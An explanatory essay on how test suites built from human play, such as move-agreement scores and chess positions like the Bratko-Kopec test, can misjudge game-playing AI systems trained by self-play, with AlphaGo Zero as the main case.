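# Can tests written from human knowledge miss abilities that AI systems learn through self-play?

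## Self-play, human-written tests, and what it means to miss an ability

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play a game against copies of itself and learn from the results. Programs trained this way play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. Some of them were given only the rules, with no human games to learn from.

Most tests of what an AI system can do come from people. Examiners write questions and supply the answers, collect positions from recorded games, or have a strong human play against the system. These tests work well when the examiners can do the task better than the system, or can at least tell a good answer from a bad one. It is less obvious that they work for a system that learned its skills without people. Such a system might be good at something no examiner thought to ask about, or might lose a mark for giving an answer better than the official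 one. Board games are the natural place to check whether this happens and how badly it distorts the results, because the rules determine who won regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves.

### The self-play loop

Chess programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades, people wrote the evaluation function by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

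AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learns that part instead. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the system's neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, written **p**, and a single value *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are noise at first.

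Before each move the program runs a tree search, that is, it looks ahead through possible continuations with the network as guide. One search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks forward, at every step taking the move *a* with the highest sum Q + U, where

U(a) = k · P(a) · √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to a)

P(a) is the probability that the network gave the move, Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through it, and k is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The program first favors moves to which the network gave a high probability. As visits to a move increase, U shrinks and Q matters more, so the program keeps favoring the move only if the positions it leads to have high values. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it,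 and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, **π**, and picks its move from those.

These search probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the raw network does, and the method depends on that difference because it lets the network learn from its own lookahead. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the positions that follow look good and 800 of the 1,600 simulations choose that move. Its search probability is then 50%.

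The game goes on to the end, and the rules decide the winner, which the program records for each position as *z*: +1 if the player to move there went on to win, −1 if not. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term measures the gap between the predicted winner and the real one. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, so in the example it pulls 5% towards 50%. The last term penalises large parameters, which is a standard way to avoid fitting the training games too closely. The improved network gives the search better starting guesses, which lead to better games and better training data, and the cycle repeats. A new network took over producing games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

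The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

The program's only outside feedback is the final score of each game. No step compares its moves with human moves, so the training neither rewards nor penalises playing like a human. The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use (called joseki), but later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Its network also predicted professional moves less often than a network of the same design trained to copy human games, though it was by far the stronger player.

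### What "rules alone" leaves in

The title of the 2017 paper promises Go "without human knowledge", and it is fair to ask how literally to take that. Silver and colleagues answer with a list of what the program did know:

1. The rules. The program knows which moves are legal, what position each one leads to and how to score a finished game. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves.
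2. A scoring method. Training used a convention called Tromp-Taylor scoring, because the usual human ways of counting are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.
3. The shape of the board. The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image, and its structure matches that grid.
4. Symmetry. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or a reflection, and (apart from the points that compensate White for moving second) after a swap of colours. Both training and search made use of this.

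AlphaGo Zero had no opening book and no list of foolish moves to avoid. Earlier programs all had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid those moves.

The designers still took the network's architecture from image recognition, chose training settings to suit it, and ran an automatic procedure to tune the constants of the search. So the title is a slight overstatement. The designers supplied knowledge of how to build a learner and a few facts that follow from the rules, but no knowledge of which moves are good.

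*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that works without the symmetry item. It used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, with a score of −1, 0 or +1 to allow for draws. In 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. "Learning from rules alone" therefore means, fairly exactly, self-play that starts from random parameters and uses no human games, examples or advice.

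Many systems use self-play, or something close to it, without meeting that definition. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by imitating human games and kept some hand-made features. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are even further from AlphaGo Zero because they start with an enormous body of human writing. Even those that developers later train by self-play still use human words and human ways of dividing up a problem in whatever they learn next. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether a finding about AlphaGo Zero holds for them.

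### Elo ratings

Claims that one program is stronger than another usually come as Elo ratings. A rating means nothing by itself; the difference between two ratings predicts the result when the players meet. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. (The 2017 manuscript prints the formula with *e* where the 10 stands here. That would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%, while the authors themselves put it at 75%, so they evidently meant 10.)

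After a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, which was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's 4,858. Ten to the power −327/400 is about 0.15, and 1/1.15 is about 0.87, so AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 games in a hundred. It won 89 of the hundred games they played. The fit is close, but this is not a strict check of the formula, because the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours a side.

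Ratings depend on which players are in the pool. Silver and colleagues included the matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because the AlphaGo ratings were unrealistically high without them, which they attributed to "self-play bias". Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. AlphaGo Zero's network rated 3,055 with the search switched off, playing its most probable move. The full program rated 2,130 points higher, a gap at which the formula gives the bare network about one win in 200,000 games. A test that does not allow the network to search is in effect testing a different player from a test that does, and the difference should not be blamed on whoever wrote the questions.

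### The parts of a test

It helps to take a test apart, since people can enter it at several points.

The *items* are the questions, positions or tasks, which somebody selects, often from recorded games or textbooks. The *answer key* determines which responses are right. It may be the move a professional played, the result of the game, or a solution that a computer has worked out. *Concept labels* are names such as "ladder", "influence" or "initiative". Testers use them to sort results (good at endgames, poor at ladders), and researchers use them when looking inside a network for signs that it represents the concept. If the test is a match, it also has *opponents*.

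A test can be human in one of these parts and not in another. If a computer proves the best move in a position from a professional game by trying every continuation, the item comes from humans but the key comes from the computer. In a match against a human champion, the rules supply the key by determining who won, but the champion's moves affect which positions come up, as the items do in a written test. When someone calls a suite of items "human-written", it helps to ask which part they mean, because a fault in the key needs a different repair from a fault in the selection of items.

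### Three ways to miss an ability, and one way to lack it

Before AlphaGo Zero existed, someone could have compiled a quiz on corner sequences from professional games, then given it to the finished program.

The quiz might include a corner position where the program prefers its new variation. The answer key gives the continuation professionals play, so the program loses the mark, and the test has *scored the ability as an error*. This is the most perverse outcome, because the score can fall as the player improves. It is also the easiest to fix, since only the answer key has to change.

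Or the quiz might leave out that part of the game, perhaps because human players rarely let it come up. Then *no item calls on the ability*, so the ability doesn't affect the score. A system could get full marks, and nobody studying the results would find any sign of what the quiz missed.

The items may also be fair and correctly keyed but too easy. Suppose a top professional solves 197 of the 200 problems in a collection, and a program that would beat this professional nine times in ten, a lead of nearly 400 Elo points, solves 199. A couple of careless slips could produce the same gap between equally strong players. Testers call this lack of room at the top of the scale a ceiling effect, and harder items fix it if anyone can write them.

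Sometimes a self-taught system scores poorly because it lacks the ability being tested, so a poor score doesn't have to mean that the test missed something. For example, human beginners at Go learn in their first lessons about ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run right across the board. AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders only much later in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A ladder test halfway through training would presumably have given it a low score, and that score would have correctly reflected its ability.

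To tell whether a test missed an ability or the system lacks it, we need evidence of the ability that doesn't depend on the suspect part of the test. Without such evidence, no result could count against the claim that the test missed it. In Go, if the answer key and the program disagree about a move, we can play the position out many times from each move and count the wins. The win counts show whether the key or the program was wrong. This check is imperfect, because a move can be best for a player who follows it up with superhuman accuracy but poor for anyone else.

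### Why the question is live in 2026

For some years this question seemed to matter only for board games, because the leading AI systems were language models, which learned mostly from human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argue that the next generation of systems should learn mainly from their own experience. They object in part to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a system's proposed action before anyone has seen what it leads to. In their view, a system trained this way cannot discover strategies the expert undervalues, which limits its performance. They would rather base rewards on an action's consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured tensile strength for one that designs materials.

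That argument is about training, but an examiner with an answer key is in much the same position as the rater. A strategy that the rater undervalues gets no reward and tends to disappear during training, whereas one that the examiner undervalues remains in the system, and the examiner misjudges what the system can do.

Silver has since left DeepMind to act on the argument. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round to date. The company's stated mission is to achieve superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* describes the goal as a system that discovers knowledge and skills "without relying on human data", but Sequoia is an investor, and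 its description is not evidence that such a system can be built. Researchers also disagree about whether one is needed. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to make considerable progress.

Silver and Sutton concede that self-taught game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems, with a single precise reward, to open-ended ones. If a system does, testing it will be harder than testing a Go program. Critics can always test a chess engine by having it play a match, but for a system that has taught itself to plan experiments or advise patients, there may be no final score, or none for years. In the meantime, the available tests will mostly be ones that people wrote.

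## When the right answer is what a human played

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a real and much larger version of the imaginary quiz on corner sequences. The test used positions from professional games of Go, and a network got a position right when it gave the move the professional had played a higher probability than any other. The share of positions a network gets right is its *move agreement*.

### The experiment

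For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a supervised network to predict the moves in human games. It had the same architecture as the network from AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, with 20 "blocks" of layers, and it also trained for three days. Its training games were played by amateurs on an internet server called KGS. Its training target gave the human move a probability of 1, replacing the search probabilities. The researchers then tested all the networks on the same professional games, from a collection called GoKifu.

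| Network | Agreement with professional moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The supervised network scored 5.3 points higher than the self-play network of the same size at matching human moves. But when a search was added to both, the self-play player was beating the supervised one within 24 hours of the start of its training. Choosing the better player by its agreement with human moves would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

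AlphaGo Zero learned a good deal of the Go that humans play, although Silver and colleagues think, perhaps rightly, that it may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". It matches the professional's move in half of positions, without having seen a human game. A Go position offers around 250 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would match the professional less than once in a hundred positions.

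Agreement rose from 49.0% to 51.3% between the smaller self-play network and the larger one, so it doesn't simply fall as these networks get stronger. The larger network also trained for much longer, and we can't tell from the table whether its size or the extra training was responsible.

### The same games with a different key

The right-hand column of the table uses the same professional games, but the answer key is the result of each game. The network's value estimate *v* and the actual result *z* both lie between −1 and +1, and the error is (z − v)²/4, averaged over positions. This equals the ordinary squared error of a probability forecast if we convert *v* into a probability of winning, p = (1 + v)/2. A network that rated every position even would score 0.25, and one that always predicted the winner with certainty would score 0.

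By that standard, the supervised network improved on ignorance by 0.043. The smaller self-play network improved on it by 0.073, about 1.7 times as much, although it had never seen people play. Scoring the same items with the second key reveals an ability that lost marks under the first.

One sentence in the manuscript contradicts this. It states that supervised learning was better at predicting the *outcome* of professional games, but the table gives both self-play networks lower errors than the supervised network. The table is more trustworthy here, because "outcome" is most likely a slip for "moves": the next sentence discusses the supervised network's higher accuracy in predicting moves.

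An older result supports the same point. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo, whose value network learned from games the program had played against itself. On positions from human expert games, a single evaluation by this network predicted the winner more accurately than 100 quick playouts by a simple policy that imitates human moves. The self-play started from a human-trained network, so the program did not learn from the rules alone, but the results of human games still revealed something it had learned from its own.

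The result key has a weakness too, because it ranks the two self-play networks in the wrong order. The larger network was part of the stronger player, yet its error was slightly higher (0.180 against 0.177). The difference is tiny and the table has no error bars, so it may mean nothing. Still, there is reason to expect such a gap, because AlphaGo Zero's value estimate is a prediction of who would win if AlphaGo Zero played both sides. A professional may reach a position that can be won only with superhuman accuracy, and then lose, so past a certain level a network that judges positions better won't necessarily predict human results better.

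### What else differed between the networks

Self-play was not the only thing that separated these networks. The supervised network learned from amateurs and then faced professionals. On amateur games it hadn't seen, it matched 60.4% of moves and had an outcome error of 0.185, both better than its scores on the professional games. Suppose, generously, that a network trained on professional games would have done as well on professionals as this one did on amateurs. Its lead in agreement over the smaller self-play network would then grow from 5.3 points to 11.4, while its deficit in predicting winners would shrink from 0.030 to 0.008. So the mismatch probably makes the first finding look weaker than it is, and the second one stronger. (Professional games may also be harder to predict for anyone, in which case both adjustments are too large.)

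The outcome comparison has a further problem, because the supervised network learned mainly to predict moves. When Silver and colleagues trained it, they gave the squared error on results a weight of only 0.01, compared with full weight in self-play. The low weight keeps the network from memorising how each game ended instead of learning to judge positions, which can happen because successive positions differ by one stone but share a single result. The 2016 team had seen this in an earlier network, which had an error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. An error of 0.37 is worse than the network would have got by calling every position even.

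The two methods also drew on very different numbers of games. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) used an earlier KGS collection of 160,000 games for the same purpose. The outcome errors are therefore a comparison of two training recipes, and they don't establish how much a system could have learned from human games with a better recipe.

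The networks chose their moves in the agreement test without looking ahead, but they used a search when they played games. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's larger network had a slightly lower rating (3,055) than AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. So the network that disagreed with professionals in half of the positions was a strong player, but it was superhuman only as part of the full program, and the table has no agreement score for the full program.

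Two other comparisons avoid the problem of search. In 2016, Silver and colleagues copied a supervised network that matched 57.0% of human moves in games it hadn't seen, and trained the copy further by self-play with winning as the only goal. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, with neither using search. This comparison measures only wins, so it confirms only that predicting people and beating them are different goals.

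In the other comparison, from the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues trained networks of four designs on one fixed set of self-play games and gave each the same search. Switching to a more modern type of layer raised agreement with professionals' moves and added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate networks for moves and values into one added about another 600 but slightly lowered agreement. So even among networks trained on the same games, higher agreement did not reliably indicate the stronger player.

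### How a perfect player gets half marks

An example with invented numbers shows how the key can do this. A test suite consists of positions from games between strong humans, and each position has exactly one best move. Half of the positions are plain, and humans find the best move in them 80% of the time. The other half are deceptive, and humans find the best move in them only 20% of the time. In these deceptive positions, 70% of the time they play one particular inferior move that looks natural.

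A perfect player always plays the best move, so it agrees with the humans in

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

of positions. An imitator that always plays the most popular human move agrees in

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75.

The imitator finds the best move in only half of the positions and still finishes 25 points ahead. Improving also lowers its score. If it learns the right move in a fraction *s* of the deceptive positions, its agreement becomes 0.75 − 0.25*s*, which falls from 75% to 50% as its play approaches perfection.

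Suppose a test gives one mark for matching the move that a randomly chosen human played in a given position. A player's expected mark is then the share of humans who would play the move it chose, so the most popular move has the highest expected mark. No player, however strong, can expect to outscore one that always picks the most popular move, and a strong player falls behind in exactly the positions where it picks a less popular one.

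A poor player could also score 50% by playing the popular move in two thirds of the positions and blunders no human would consider in the rest, since 2/3 × 0.75 = 50%. Move agreement cannot distinguish this player from the perfect one, though a single game between them probably would.

In the real experiment, the gap between the networks of equal size was about 5 points, far less than 25. Deceptive positions may be much rarer in professional play than in the example, or AlphaGo Zero's network may misjudge some of them too without search to correct it.

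### Where agreement does track strength

Move agreement still works rather well as a measure among players that all learn by imitation. Maddison and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on human games and had each one play, without search, against GnuGo, an older Go program. They also asked a co-author, a 6-dan player (a strong amateur), to predict the human moves in a sample of positions.

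| Player | Agreement with human moves | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| 6-dan human | 52% (±5.8) | 100% |

As the networks get larger, they match human moves more often and play better. This is to be expected, because a network that learns only from human moves can improve mainly by finding more of the good moves humans find, and each of those is correct under the answer key.

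The human player is the exception, having matched the recorded moves about as often as the networks did but won every game against GnuGo. The same row shows that a strong human chooses a different move from other humans in roughly half of all positions. This makes AlphaGo Zero's 49.0% look less strange, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

Maddison and colleagues also mention a network by two other researchers, Clark and Storkey, that won 86% of its games against GnuGo even though its move agreement was only 44.4%. The 3-layer network had a higher agreement, 48.0%, but won far fewer games. Clark and Storkey had left out an input showing how recently each stone was played. That input is very helpful for predicting a person's next move, but they believed it would hurt the network's play. Maddison and colleagues did not test this belief. If it is right, move agreement partly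 measures knowledge of people's habits, which doesn't help a network win at Go.

Knowing how people play can still be useful. In the first AlphaGo, the network trained on human games guided the search better than a copy further trained through self-play, even though the copy beat it head-to-head. In 2016, AlphaGo's developers guessed that this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while the copy had concentrated on the single move it rated best.

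### Does disagreement show that humans are wrong?

In a blog post about the 2017 results, Gavin Leech uses the agreement score to estimate how often human experts err. AlphaGo Zero plays far beyond peak human ability and would choose a different move from a peak human half of the time, so Leech argues that a peak human makes suboptimal moves at least half of the time. He adds that people should have mastered Go more completely than messier fields, because it has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback. He therefore expects experts in those fields to make suboptimal decisions at least half of the time too.

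The first part of this argument holds in the worked example. A perfect player disagrees with the humans in half of the positions, and the humans are wrong in exactly those positions. But this assumes that each position has only one best move. If every position had two equally good moves, and every player chose between them by tossing a coin, two perfect players would disagree half of the time without either making a mistake.

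Equally good moves are common in Go, because winning by half a point is worth as much as winning by fifty. A player who is well ahead can often choose among many moves that all keep the win. A commenter under Leech's post notes that AlphaGo played very safe moves when ahead, while humans also play for enjoyment. Leech replies that enjoyment can't have mattered much in the big public matches. That may be true, but two players who care only about winning can still choose different winning moves.

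A perfect player's rate of disagreement with humans is an upper bound on the human error rate, not a lower bound. Every human error produces a disagreement, because the perfect player always chooses one of the best moves. If AlphaGo Zero's larger network were perfect, its 51.3% agreement with professionals would show that they err in *at most* 48.7% of positions. To conclude that they err in at least that many, Leech would have to show that there is hardly ever a second good move.

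Leech's first two premises describe different players. The full program, with its search, is far beyond human ability, but the disagreements half of the time came from the bare network, which rates below AlphaGo Fan. Some of them must be the network's own mistakes. The 6-dan amateur disagreed with recorded human moves about as often, and that doesn't mean half of those moves were bad.

Leech also notes in the comments that his argument treats a game as a set of independent moves, though he isn't sure how much this weakens it. It weakens it somewhat, because a single difference of judgement, say over whether to fight on the left side of the board, can produce a string of disagreements, and counting each as a separate error inflates the total. The count also doesn't measure how much each error reduces the chance of winning. A professional who gave up a hundredth of a percent in winning chances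 on every second move would fit Leech's description and still be playing superbly.

Professionals surely make many suboptimal moves, given how badly they lose to these programs. Measuring how many would require evidence other than disagreement with the program, such as playing positions out from both moves or, if the game is small enough, computing the best move.

### Two moves the key would have marked wrong

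Backgammon players have had a similar dispute. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote in the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself. It also used some hand-made input features, as Silver and colleagues point out, so it did not learn from the rules alone. Its best-known departure from expert play was in the opening. With a roll of 4 and 1, players traditionally used the 4 to bring one piece down from the middle of the board and the 1 to place another alone on a valuable point, where it could be hit. TD-Gammon played the 4 the same way but used the 1 to separate its two rearmost pieces.

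This move would have been wrong under an answer key based on expert play at the time. As players usually tell the story, experts doubted the move until simulated games supported it, and most then adopted it. These simulations, called rollouts, play the game out many times from each candidate move with random dice. By the end of the decade, the same move would have been right under an up-to-date key, without any change in the program. Rollout results at least depend on who wins, though they are not a fully independent check, because the program playing both sides may share the blind spots of the one being tested.

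The more famous case is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* quotes the South Korean professional An Young-gil, who called it a "rare and intriguing" play. Accounts of the match commonly put the chance that a human would have chosen it at about one in 10,000. That figure is an estimate from AlphaGo's own model of human play, rather than a count from actual games. If it is roughly right, a test suite with an answer key based on human moves would almost never give AlphaGo credit for the move.

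In the 2016 paper's design, the supervised network, which models human play, supplies the starting probabilities for the search. The move's low probability therefore counted against it, but the lookahead outweighed that disadvantage.

AlphaGo won that game, but one win is poor evidence of a single move's quality, because a much stronger player can win despite a mediocre move. The move is also not a clean example of learning without people. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating 100,000 games by top amateurs. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, which a DeepMind spokesperson compared to move 37, are a better example because AlphaGo Zero learned them without human games.

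### Chess models that aim for agreement

In chess, one group of researchers built the Maia models to predict what a human of a given rating would play. *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020) describes nine of them, each trained on games from a different rating band. They matched between 46% and 52% of human moves, more than either Stockfish or Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) also puts Maia's agreement above 50%, in a game that averages more than 30 legal moves per turn. As in Go, a model trained to imitate people agrees with them more often than far stronger engines do.

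Each Maia model predicts moves most accurately in games near the rating band it was trained on. A test that used weak club players' moves as the answer key would therefore tend to rank a model of weak club players above a model of strong ones. The score measures how closely a model matches a particular group of people, so if the group makes mistakes, the top scorer must make them too.

Maia-2, the successor, is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's objective as matching human play at the chosen level, mistakes included, and studies what happens when the rating changes while the position and the network stay fixed. The "right" answer to the same position can therefore change with the rating.

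Maddison and colleagues had found something similar in Go. Their network won 49.2% of its games against a fixed opponent when set to imitate a 1-dan player, and 67.9% when set to imitate a 9-dan. An imitator can evidently play below the best level it has learned because it is imitating a weaker player.

*Chessformer* (2026) contrasts predicting human moves with the traditional aim of chess programming, which was to maximise strength. *Matilda* (2026) calls the newest model, Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Maia-3 as a model that mimics human rather than superhuman play, including human biases. These researchers treat human likeness and strength as separate targets, so it is sensible to read an agreement score as a measure of likeness rather than strength.

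Agreement with human moves is a rather blunt measure, even of human likeness. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) cites differences in style, creativity and irrationality as reasons human moves are hard to predict, so we shouldn't expect any model to come near 100%. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to individual players, which improved average agreement by only 0.5%, and it takes its results as a sign of how limited the measure is for judging style. According to *Matilda*, other researchers gained 4 to 5 points, but they needed at least 5,000 games from each player.

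The moves on which a human model and a strong engine disagree can be more informative. *Modeling the Centaur* had Maia and Leela play as a team against Stockfish and compared their recommendations wherever they differed. The paper looked for known human biases, such as a reluctance to move pieces backwards. Maia was no more averse to backward moves than Leela was, but Leela was more likely to make moves along the sides of the board.

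The same could be done for Go. KataGo, a strong open-source program, has a human-imitation network that predicts the moves of players of a chosen strength and era, which gives an estimate of h(m), the share of humans who would play each move. An examiner could use it to find positions where most humans would choose one move and a self-taught program chooses another, then play those positions out from both moves. In some positions the program's move would be a mistake, and in others the two moves would be about equally good. In the rest, the program's move would be better, and the old answer key would need correcting.

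## Which positions and tasks a human-written suite contains

Correcting a test suite's answer key does not change which items people chose to include. Even if every answer is right, the suite may contain no items that require a particular ability, or none hard enough to show how far that ability goes.

### Positions that people reach

A suite compiled from human games samples the positions that come up when humans play. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences show how a self-taught player can reach positions outside that sample. Silver and colleagues recorded which sequence the program played most often at different points in its three-day training run. After 10 hours it was a weak corner move. After 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines in from both edges. Professionals often play this too, but the program later played a new variation more often.

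The imaginary quiz on professionals' corner sequences would therefore have covered the sequence the program favoured at 47 hours, but not the one it favoured later. Even with a corrected answer key, the quiz could test only the move that departs from the old sequences. It couldn't test whether the program could continue well after that move, because the moves that follow lead to positions that no professional game contained.

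Adding more items from the same source helps only if the source contains what is missing. Suppose a kind of decision comes up in 2% of the positions in human games. A random sample of 24 positions has a 62% chance of containing no examples of it, while a sample of 1,500 should include about 30. If the decision never comes up in human games, a larger sample of those games won't include it either.

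Human positions can still reveal a lot about a self-taught player. Silver and colleagues started games between AlphaZero and Stockfish from human openings, and AlphaZero won convincingly from each. They took this as a sign that it had mastered a wide range of chess. Its skill evidently carried over to positions that people had chosen, so tests built from human positions are most likely to miss abilities that matter mainly in positions people avoid or never think of.

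### How people compiled the chess suites

Compilers pick positions that illustrate something they already consider important, so few suites are random samples, even of human play. Lang and Smith (1993) assembled about 5,500 positions for testing chess programs, mostly by scanning chess books.

The Bratko-Kopec test, which Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published in 1982, has only 24 positions. Twelve are tactical, so the solution depends on immediate threats and captures. The other twelve call for a "lever", a pawn move that challenges the opponent's pawns and changes the pawn structure. According to Kopec Chess Services, the test is meant to judge a player, human or machine, by whether they have certain knowledge. The player has two minutes per position and names up to four moves in order of preference. The best move earns one point if listed first, half a point if second, and less if third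 or fourth.

In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*, Marsland objects that the suite is too small and leaves out many important ideas, but his results also show that its human-chosen positions exposed a real weakness in the programs of the day. He collected results for 21 programs, most of them entrants to the 1989 computer chess championship. None solved position 2, and only one solved position 23. Both positions involve giving up a pawn for a long-term advantage somewhere in the best line of play, and human masters understood such sacrifices better than the programs did.

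The Strategic Test Suite, which Swaminathan Natarajan and Dann Corbit began around 2008, has 1,500 positions, with 100 for each theme. The themes include knight outposts, open files and diagonals, and "square vacancy" (jomega, *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*). Natarajan, posting as swami in the forum thread *Strategic Test Suite (STS) v1.0 is available for testing*, explains how he chose the positions for the first theme. He took most of them from games played by Rybka, then a leading chess engine, and looked for moments when it undermined the opponent's pawns. He then had an older version of Rybka analyse each candidate for about a minute, and kept the position only if the engine rated the best move more than 0.20 above the second best, where a pawn is worth about 1.

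So the positions in this suite came largely from a machine, while a human chose the theme. The cut-off is sensible, since it removes positions with two almost equally good moves. But it also removes any position where one move is much better for a reason Rybka couldn't see within a minute. A stronger engine that understood the difference would get no chance to show it. And if its strategic idea had no name among the themes, nobody would have gone looking for examples. (Researchers have since built chess positions from concepts they found inside AlphaZero, which avoids starting from a human list.)

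### A beginner's topic that came late

Test writers also decide how hard each item is, usually from experience with people. AlphaGo Zero learned Go partly in the order that people do. Silver and colleagues describe a game from three hours into training, when it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of life and death (which groups of stones can survive), influence and territory. At 70 hours, it fought several battles at once, including a complicated ko, a fight in which the players can keep recapturing the same point.

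Ladders were an exception because people learn them as beginners, but the program learned them only late in training. A person can follow a ladder across the board by eye because the same simple pattern repeats. The program may have taken so long because its network had to learn from game results that a stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a capture works.

Suppose a Go exam has ten grades, tests ladders in grade 1, and ends when a candidate fails a grade. A half-trained AlphaGo Zero might have failed grade 1 and been rated a beginner, though it could have answered many questions from grades 5 and 6. The examiners would be wrong to infer from its weakness at ladders that it lacked the skills tested in later grades. If the exam asked every question and added up the marks, AlphaGo Zero would lose only the marks for ladders because of this weakness.

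The reverse inference also fails. For a good part of its training, this program could solve grade 6 problems without knowing ladders, although a teacher can safely assume that a person who solves such problems knows them. Testers therefore need to estimate difficulty separately for self-taught systems, or at least report results for each topic, because a single total can't show that a player is far ahead in one topic and behind in another.

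### When the items are too easy

Testers often describe the relation between ability and difficulty with the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It puts a candidate's ability θ and an item's difficulty *b* on the same scale, and gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the item in place of the opponent. One unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

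We learn most about a candidate from answers we can't predict. In the Rasch model, the information from one item is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the candidate's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b, which makes P 0.5. If ability is 4 units above difficulty, P is 0.982 and the information is about 0.018. A test made of such easy items needs about 14 times as many items to be as precise as a test matched to the candidate's ability.

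Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred well-matched items give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 units, or about 35 Elo points. If the items are 4 units too easy, the total falls to 1.77 and the standard error rises to 0.75 units, or about 131 Elo points. Reducing the error to 35 Elo points would then take about 1,400 of these easy items.

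Even that is optimistic, because the model assumes that every miss reflects the candidate's ability. Near the top of a real test, many misses come from wrong answer keys, ambiguous items or bad luck with the time limit, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't remove these misses. The model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, but ladders show that this is false for AlphaGo Zero.

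By 1989, chess programs were close to the maximum score on the tactical half of the Bratko-Kopec test. In Marsland's results, three programs solved all 12 positions and eight solved 11. The eight misses were spread over five positions with no pattern. Deep Thought, which went on to win the championship, was one of the eight programs that solved 11. It solved 17 of the 24 positions overall, and four programs solved more. Marsland also notes that Belle, which scored about 18 in 1981, was weaker than the programs that matched its score eight years later.

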